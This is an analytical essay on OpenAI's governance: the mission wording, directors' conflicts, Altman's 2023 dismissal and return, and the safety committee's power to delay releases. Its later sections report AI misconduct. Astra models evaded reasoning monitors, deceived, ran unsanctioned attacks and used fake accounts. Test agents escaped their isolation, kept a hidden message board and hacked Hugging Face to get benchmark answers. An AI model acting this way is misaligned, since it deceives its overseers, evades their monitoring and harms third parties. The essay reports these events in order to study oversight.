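The nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from a different document, its annual US tax return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared versions of the mission statement. The 2022 and 2023 returns gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return, released in November 2025, gave it only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

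Gioino reports that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but the article's transcriptions show it only in those two years. The older returns did mention building or deploying "safe AI technology", so the nonprofit did remove every reference to safety. It also removed the words about financial return, which had been in every version since 2016. That change may be more revealing, because the organization had just given its investors uncapped shares.

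OpenAI says "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it. He probably overstates the legal problem, because a tax return doesn't amend a certificate and the mission-only rule refers to safety directly. It would also be strange to argue that a technology benefits all of humanity while doing it enormous harm.

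A mission to ensure that AI "benefits" humanity is easier to satisfy than one to ensure that it "safely benefits" humanity. A director who accepts a serious risk for a larger expected gain can argue that humanity comes out ahead on average. That argument would be harder to make if the mission included the word "safely".

The old returns might help a court decide between these readings. In *Oberly*, Fred Kirby's siblings relied on a letter in which their father hoped the family would manage the charity for generations. Walsh gave the letter no legal weight because the certificate was clear, but he accepted that such a letter might help resolve an ambiguity. A lawyer arguing that OpenAI's mission includes safety could likewise cite the 2022 and 2023 returns, and OpenAI could respond with the 2024 return.

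The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety, could also guide directors. The company has agreed to publish it and use it in carrying out the mission. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival close to building AGI isn't in the company's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

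### Directors' outside interests

Courts defer to directors who are disinterested, and several of OpenAI's directors have interests in firms that deal with it. The critics behind *OpenAI Report Card* list these examples, drawing partly on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman:

| Firm | Who has an interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, which makes AI chips | Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own shares | A $20 billion contract |
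| Helion Energy, which is developing fusion power | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
| Sierra, which sells AI customer service | Taylor is chief executive | Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |

Helion accounts for most of the value of Altman's reported stakes in companies doing business with OpenAI. The holdings alone don't establish that anyone breached a duty, though the critics describe a pattern of self-dealing. Under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, disinterested directors can protect a deal from challenge if they know the important facts and approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. When OpenAI signed the Cerebras contract, its company board had seven members, so five could have considered it without Altman and D'Angelo. The legal result would depend on what the two men told their colleagues and whether they took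 part in the decision, and the critics' list of holdings doesn't show either.

Recusal from a vote on a chip contract doesn't remove a director's whole conflict of interest. The board may later have to decide whether to pause the training of a dangerous model, and a pause could reduce OpenAI's demand for chips and electricity, and with it the value of Cerebras or Helion. A director with a financial interest in either company would then have a private reason to favor continuing, on a question where the mission-only rule bars directors from considering anything but the mission. It would be impractical for Altman to recuse himself from all such decisions while serving as chief executive.

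The memorandum deals with conflicts in fairly general terms. Paragraph 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and three company committees of only independent directors, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Directors don't have to sell their outside holdings or disclose publicly when they abstain. The annual training for dual directors, under paragraph 21, is meant to teach them that they serve only the mission. That fits the Foundation's board but is confusing for OpenAI Group's directors, who must also consider the stockholders on ordinary business.

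Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when directors' two roles have conflicted, what the directors decided, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings as OpenAI prepares to go public.

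## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

A board's strongest power over management is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Wednesday he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Much of the detail in this section comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. Most of the witnesses had a financial or reputational stake in their version of events.

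### What the directors knew

Six people sat on the board that fall. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced the dismissal.

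The independent directors relied on managers to tell them what the company was doing, and managers sometimes didn't. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this didn't surprise her because she was used to "the board not being very informed about things", according to trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony calls for some caution because she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), but it agrees with Toner's on this point.

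Boards don't usually approve individual products, and a chief executive who launches one without asking the directors hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. But OpenAI's directors were supposed to judge whether its technology would benefit humanity, and they could hardly do that if they heard about a release when the public did.

A dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, was more serious. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need this review. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever described what appears to be the same episode to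 the independent directors and connected it with GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard about it from Murati. He never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model was eventually reviewed.

Musk's lawyers alleged at the trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Murati's testimony supports the narrower charge that he misled a colleague about whether it needed one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists another safety matter, the deployment of GPT-4 in India, among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

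The directors didn't base their decision on any one of these incidents. McCauley testified that they had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors have a legal duty to monitor the organization, which they can't do if they don't believe the information they receive. In court, Altman denied being dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

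### The memo and the count of votes

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that it hadn't seemed feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors, including Zilis, left the board in quick succession, and the independent directors began to discuss Altman with Sutskever. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

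Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

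Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the stories. For example, Sutskever wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, apparently after hearing it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap. In the memo he suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know whether the directors had interviewed any of them. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people involved himself, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

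Murati was already complaining in September 2022, when she wrote a document, apparently for Altman to read, saying that constant panic "generates chaos and churn" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). So she probably believed what she told Sutskever. But if much of a 52-page memo comes from one colleague, its length is little evidence of how many people would confirm it.

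The directors were also worried about losing one of their votes. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She said in an interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point told Altman he supported removing her.

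Willison (2023) quoted the essayist Gwern's argument that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing directors who agreed with him. On a board of five, that majority would have been Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, so the argument depends on how Sutskever would have voted. Altman may have had no such plan. But a majority of the six directors was four, so D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever could dismiss him only if they all agreed.

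### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday, November 16, the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, where he was staying for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells this scene from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

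In their public statement, the directors wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. They expressed the utmost confidence in Murati and expected a seamless transition. Brockman lost the chair of the board and was supposed to stay on as president, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that night, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

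Over the weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, a co-founder. Sutskever testified that they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies. Sutskever recalled that the Anthropic leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He opposed the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and Toner seemed to him the most supportive.

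Toner publicly denied this after Sutskever's testimony was released. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her as writing that she hadn't been the one who made the call happen, and that she disagreed with his recollection that other directors supported a merger. They differ less about the call than it seems, because Sutskever had said he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first contact. They flatly disagree about the directors' support for a merger, and their statements alone can't settle it, because Sutskever was recalling his impression of a short conversation almost two years earlier and couldn't remember whether anyone had argued for the merger, while Toner had reason to resist the suggestion that she wanted to hand OpenAI to a competitor.

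By then the directors needed someone to run the company. Murati had been interim chief executive for two days and was already trying to bring Altman back. The directors were also talking to Altman. D'Angelo looked for an arrangement his colleagues would accept, but Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told him that what he proposed didn't work. On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision, and Murati apparently refused to sign it. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

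Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting early Sunday evening. When he asked how the discussions were going, she answered "directionally very bad". She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and remained convinced that he couldn't be chief executive. Altman testified that the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026).

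Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced a new research team led by Altman and Brockman. On Monday, 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave, according to Fortune (2023). The total later passed 750, by Field's count. OpenAI had only about 770 employees, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that relays a Bloomberg report. In their letter, the employees said they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board stepped down and Altman and Brockman came back. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after firing Altman on a video call. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

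The board agreed to rehire Altman on Tuesday, November 21. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. The outgoing directors prevailed on some points, since neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at that time and the new board promised an independent review. Microsoft received the right to send a nonvoting observer. In OpenAI's announcement of the new board, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

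### Why a valid vote failed

The directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board governed the company directly, and four votes out of six were enough. After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four remaining directors. Employees and investors had no say in who sat on the board, so the three could have kept Shear indefinitely.

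But the board couldn't make anyone work for the new chief executive. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's software, name and contracts, and these were worth much less without the few hundred people who knew how to build the next model. Employees normally resign one at a time, and each has to find another job, so a board can wait for them to calm down. In this case, Microsoft's Satya Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman, so a research team could leave on Monday and be working together again within weeks.

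Microsoft was also better placed than other employers to make such an offer, because it had paid for OpenAI's growth and already had access to its technology. According to Hao's book, some of Dario Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI found after the 2019 investment that this access went further than Altman had told them. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying because it seemed to her to describe complete control.

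Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a pending purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees could expect to sell some of their shares soon if the company recovered, but the shares might become nearly worthless if it broke up. Altman's return was the quickest way to rescue the sale. Many signatories had also worked with Altman for years, and they complained in the letter that the board had "undermined our mission and company". Sutskever testified that he hadn't been worried about his own equity. Both money and loyalty gave employees reason to sign, so the letter doesn't show which mattered more.

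The threat also became stronger as more people signed the letter. A researcher might have been content to stay at OpenAI under a new chief executive, but not if most of the team left. Once several hundred people had signed, even those with no strong view of Altman had a reason to join them.

Nobody found out how many of the employees who threatened to leave would have done so. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and Microsoft would have had to match the pay and the lost shares of hundreds of people. Perhaps a third would have stayed. But the directors had only a few days to decide whether the employees were bluffing, and they couldn't undo the result if they guessed wrong.

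Staff at an AI company can therefore have something close to a veto over the choice of chief executive, even though no document gives them one. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, but staff can also use this power against a chief executive. If Altman had abandoned the mission and his researchers had cared enough about it, they could have threatened to leave unless the board removed him.

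### Toner's remark about destroying the company

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but his answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

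Toner's argument was good in principle. OpenAI's stated mission is about what happens to humanity, and the company's survival matters only as a means to that mission. A charity set up to cure a disease should be willing to close if it discovers that its laboratory is spreading the disease. OpenAI's Charter reflects similar reasoning in its promise to stop competing with a careful rival. The directors have a duty to protect the nonprofit's assets, but they also have to advance its goals, which an asset could endanger.

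It is much harder to argue that the circumstances were extreme enough in November 2023. The directors had accused Altman of dishonesty and had not announced any danger from a particular model. The AI critic Marcus defends Toner partly on these grounds in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He points out that the directors saw no safety problem serious enough to require ending the company, and that they stepped aside when they had to choose between Altman's return and the company's collapse. In his view, this proves that they wanted to preserve it.

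The collapse of OpenAI wouldn't have stopped its work. Most of the researchers would presumably have continued it at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders and where no charity could have dismissed Altman. To see the collapse as serving the mission, the directors would have had to believe that humanity was safer with those researchers at Microsoft than at OpenAI under Altman. The benefits of the move would have been small and uncertain compared with the permanent loss of the nonprofit's control. It might have delayed dangerous research by several months, and some of the staff might have gone to a more cautious company.

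Toner's remark may also have been a bargaining tactic. Directors who admit that they can't accept the company's collapse will lose to anyone who can threaten it, so it helps them to seem willing to accept it. If that was her purpose, she probably chose the wrong audience, because the executives needed reassurance that somebody had a plan. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", and employees who believed that had one more reason to look for secure jobs at Microsoft.

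In December 2023, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during the crisis (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### Would a more careful board have won?

Sutskever blamed the directors' process, which he testified "was rushed" because "the board was inexperienced" in board matters. His criticism is more believable because it covers his own conduct, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

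Plenty of evidence supports his explanation. The directors didn't investigate the memo fully, and they didn't put the allegations to Altman or warn their main partner. They publicly accused him of lacking candor but gave no example, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an unexplained accusation. Sutskever had worked with the staff since 2015, yet he badly misjudged them and didn't expect them to feel strongly either way.

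The directors' worst mistake was probably to rely on Murati without first securing her support. They had used her complaints about Altman's management to build their case and then chosen her to replace him, but she had not wanted him to leave. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner complained that Murati was "remarkably passive" and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Toner said Murati was checking the direction of the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women could be right. Murati's public support might have changed a lot of minds, and experienced directors would have secured it before voting or delayed the vote.

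In June 2026 Murati said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to bring Altman back. This was a guess, and she was judging her own decision, but she was better placed than the directors to know what the staff would do.

Toner and McCauley drew a different lesson, writing in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it would have been OpenAI. On this view even excellent directors would have lost, because the people with a financial interest in Altman's return also controlled the labor and computing power that the nonprofit needed most. The argument is convenient for Toner and McCauley because it excuses their own conduct as directors, but it could still be right.

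Suppose the directors had taken two months and hired outside lawyers, who interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and a dozen others and gave Altman a chance to respond. Suppose they had also found a successor who agreed to stay whatever happened, waited until employees had sold their shares, and published three well-documented examples of deception when they dismissed Altman. More of the staff would surely have accepted the decision, and Nadella would have found it more awkward to offer Altman a job the same weekend.

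If the directors had held an open inquiry first, they might never have reached the vote. A dozen interviews at a company of 770 people would not have stayed secret for two months. Altman rallied almost the entire staff within three days of losing his job, and an inquiry would have given him weeks to do it while he still ran the company. He could also have tried again to remove Toner. The directors acted quickly and in secret partly because they feared an open inquiry would fail, which was reasonable given their bare majority.

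A slower inquiry might also have changed the decision. Kwon might have contradicted Murati's account, or Lightcap might have remembered the Y Combinator story differently. The directors might then have kept Altman with a warning and closer supervision. That would have been a success for a careful process, even though the board would have appeared to outsiders to have done nothing.

The directors' haste probably explains why nearly everyone turned against them so quickly. They had nothing to fall back on because the nonprofit depended on its staff and Microsoft. A careful board would have had a fair chance of succeeding if Murati and Sutskever had publicly stood by the decision. Without their support, it would probably have lost too, but more slowly. A single case can't establish much more than this, particularly one in which the directors made so many avoidable mistakes.

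### The WilmerHale review

The new board set up a committee of two, Taylor and Summers, to oversee the promised review. On December 8, 2023, the committee hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. They finished in March 2024.

According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman led to his dismissal. It concluded that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They acted quickly, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted within their "broad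 discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. This is compatible with the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo, because the directors could have seen that episode as evidence that Altman misled people, even if they didn't think the model was dangerous. Still, safety and honesty are hard to separate at an organization like OpenAI, because directors who can't believe what they hear about a safety review have a safety problem even if the model turns out to be harmless. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

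A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal, so the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal doesn't settle whether the board was entitled to remove him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive's false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model later proves safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that they could prove the facts, but his view of directors' role is an ordinary one.

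Taylor and Summers announced their full confidence in Altman and Brockman along with the findings. OpenAI never published the report, so outsiders can't tell which of Sutskever's allegations WilmerHale investigated or whether it thought Altman had lied. The summary confirms that the directors believed he hadn't been candid, but not whether they were right. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a harsh verdict would have reopened the crisis that the agreement had ended. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he said he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the whole episode was that the firm, in her view, did not tell the public what had really happened.

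The board's membership changed almost completely in less than four months.

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before November 17, 2023 | Brockman (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the dismissal | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Summers |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Summers |

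The three women who joined in March 2024 had far more experience of large organizations than the directors they replaced. Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These changes might well prevent another rushed decision. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned that the new directors didn't have the same kind of safety experience as the old ones.

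Altman's position is stronger now in one respect, because dismissing him requires the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. On the present board, that means six of the eight directors other than Altman. The rule wouldn't have prevented his dismissal in 2023, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the only directors who didn't work for OpenAI, and all three voted against him.

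## The power to halt a model's release

The OpenAI Foundation can keep a dangerous model off the market without dismissing anyone. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI Group to make a model safer, and can halt the release if the committee isn't satisfied. Directors who use this power are more likely to succeed than those who dismissed Altman in 2023, because a delay of a few weeks gives employees little reason to resign.

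### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's return as chief executive, to make recommendations on safety. According to OpenAI (2024), Bret Taylor led the committee, and its other first members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on the safety of his own company's models. Paul Nakasone joined in June.

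The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices, and in September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee without Altman or Taylor. Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, took over as chair. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

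That announcement gave the committee its power "along with the full board", which still included Altman, so it was unclear whether the committee could act alone. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The agreements with California and Delaware later that year also gave the power to the committee itself.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, apparently bringing it to five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano need only one of those three to agree with them. On the Foundation's full board, they would need four more votes.

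### Approval by contract

Since the recapitalization, OpenAI Group has had its own board, which has no general duty to obey a committee of another corporation. OpenAI therefore agreed, in paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, that the Foundation and the company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the attorney general the contract but has not published it.

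An approval right lets the committee block an action by withholding its consent. Paragraph 11 also lets it require safety measures on its own initiative, up to halting a release, even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Without the clause about thresholds, managers could argue that the committee had to accept the result once a model passed the agreed tests. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

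The committee also needs information. Paragraph 10 lets Kolter observe the company's board meetings and entitles him to whatever safety information its directors receive. This doesn't help him if managers keep a problem from the directors.

If OpenAI Group released a model without the committee's approval, the Foundation could sue its subsidiary for breach of contract or replace the company's directors. Either step would presumably need a vote of the Foundation's board, where directors who also sit on the company's board hold most of the votes.

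The memorandum leaves some doubt about how far the committee's powers extend. It ties the approval right to "current practice" before the recapitalization and to a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release. It's also debatable whether the committee can stop work on a model that nobody plans to sell. Halting a release is the strongest measure that paragraph 11 names, so a company lawyer might argue that the committee can't halt training. But paragraph 9 gives the committee oversight of model "development and deployment", and oversight of development would mean very little if the committee had to wait for a launch before acting.

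### GPT-6 Astra, from testing to release

Managers make many decisions before a model reaches the committee. They follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on testing models for dangerous abilities and choosing safeguards to match. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the framework's Critical level for hacking. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said its tests could not rule out that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Working with expert testers, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into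 a working attack. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

| Stage | What happened with Astra | What the committee could do | What it needed to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI paused some runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack | Require safer conditions before work resumed | Any failure to contain a model |
| Capability tests | OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level | Ask for more tests | What the tests had left out |
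| Safeguards | OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and added monitoring | Require stronger protection | How the safeguards had failed |
| Release | OpenAI released Astra on September 3 | Withhold approval or order a delay | The results, early enough to study them |
| After release | OpenAI monitored Astra's use of tools | Require new restrictions | Reports of misuse and misbehavior |

Some of the results were reassuring. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

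But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read this reasoning. Managers judged the safeguards sufficient. A committee member could have accepted all the test results and still wanted to delay the release until the monitors improved, and paragraph 11 would have allowed that delay.

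The committee had no settled standard for making that judgment. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August. In 2024 the company promised that the committee would approve its criteria for launching models, so the committee may share responsibility for the gap.

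OpenAI described Astra's safety work in both of its September posts without mentioning the committee. If the contract works as the memorandum describes, the committee must have approved the release, or at least chosen not to stop it. Outsiders can't tell whether it asked for any changes first.

The committee also hears mainly about the company's own tests. On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) relays one example, in which the model used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, and the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so the two findings could both be correct. Still, directors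 deciding on a release would want to see both sets of results.

### Kolter's evidence about delays

In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter described the committee's role as covering "the entire swath of safety and security issues". These range from models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

He gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

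This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. It also weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. In October 2025, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

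Two delays are hard to interpret without knowing which models they affected, how long they lasted and how many releases the committee reviewed. Kolter didn't identify the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes. Managers might have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the committee asked for a few days when they weren't ready to launch anyway. A real test of the committee's power would be a delay that managers opposed and that cost the company a lot of money.

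### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

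Management probably made this decision. A company executive explained it, citing the company's own test results as the reason. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise attributes the choice to OpenAI. Jackson calls it a "seemingly unilateral decision", but he is arguing that governments should make such choices, so the phrase doesn't rule out that the committee took part.

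OpenAI would also have had good reason to mention a committee veto. Its first annual report on progress toward the mission was nearly due, and a veto would have shown both attorneys general that the new structure worked. But the company may keep the committee's deliberations confidential even when they would reflect well on it.

The committee could have influenced the decision without voting on it. Managers who expect a refusal have little reason to ask for approval and may prefer to withdraw a model themselves. Christiano, who has spent much of his career working on the kind of misbehavior Jain described, had joined the committee 19 days earlier, though that may be a coincidence.

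The decision is weak evidence about nonprofit control, since a company not controlled by a nonprofit might have done the same. It shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons at an awkward time. The decision came the day before DevDay, the company's conference for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models in response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

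The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test of the committee because no release decision came before it. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to sell carried out most of the attack during internal tests of its hacking ability. A committee that reviewed only launches would not have reviewed that model.

The trouble began in May, during training runs in which OpenAI meant to keep its AI agents isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and also used it to reach the internet. By late June some had administrator access. According to Not For Private Gain, employees linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required".

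The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed the tests. By July 8 the agents had internet access and a message board again. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

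By then, managers and staff had made several decisions that fell within the committee's oversight of model development. They ran the tests without the safeguards OpenAI uses on its products, left out the monitors that read agents' reasoning, and restarted the tests after the crash. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

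There is no public record that anyone told the committee about these signals before the attack. The committee probably didn't know about the message board. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using it in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know it existed or understand how much the agents were communicating, so Kolter is unlikely to have been warned about it. He might have heard about the crash, though it could have looked like an ordinary technical failure.

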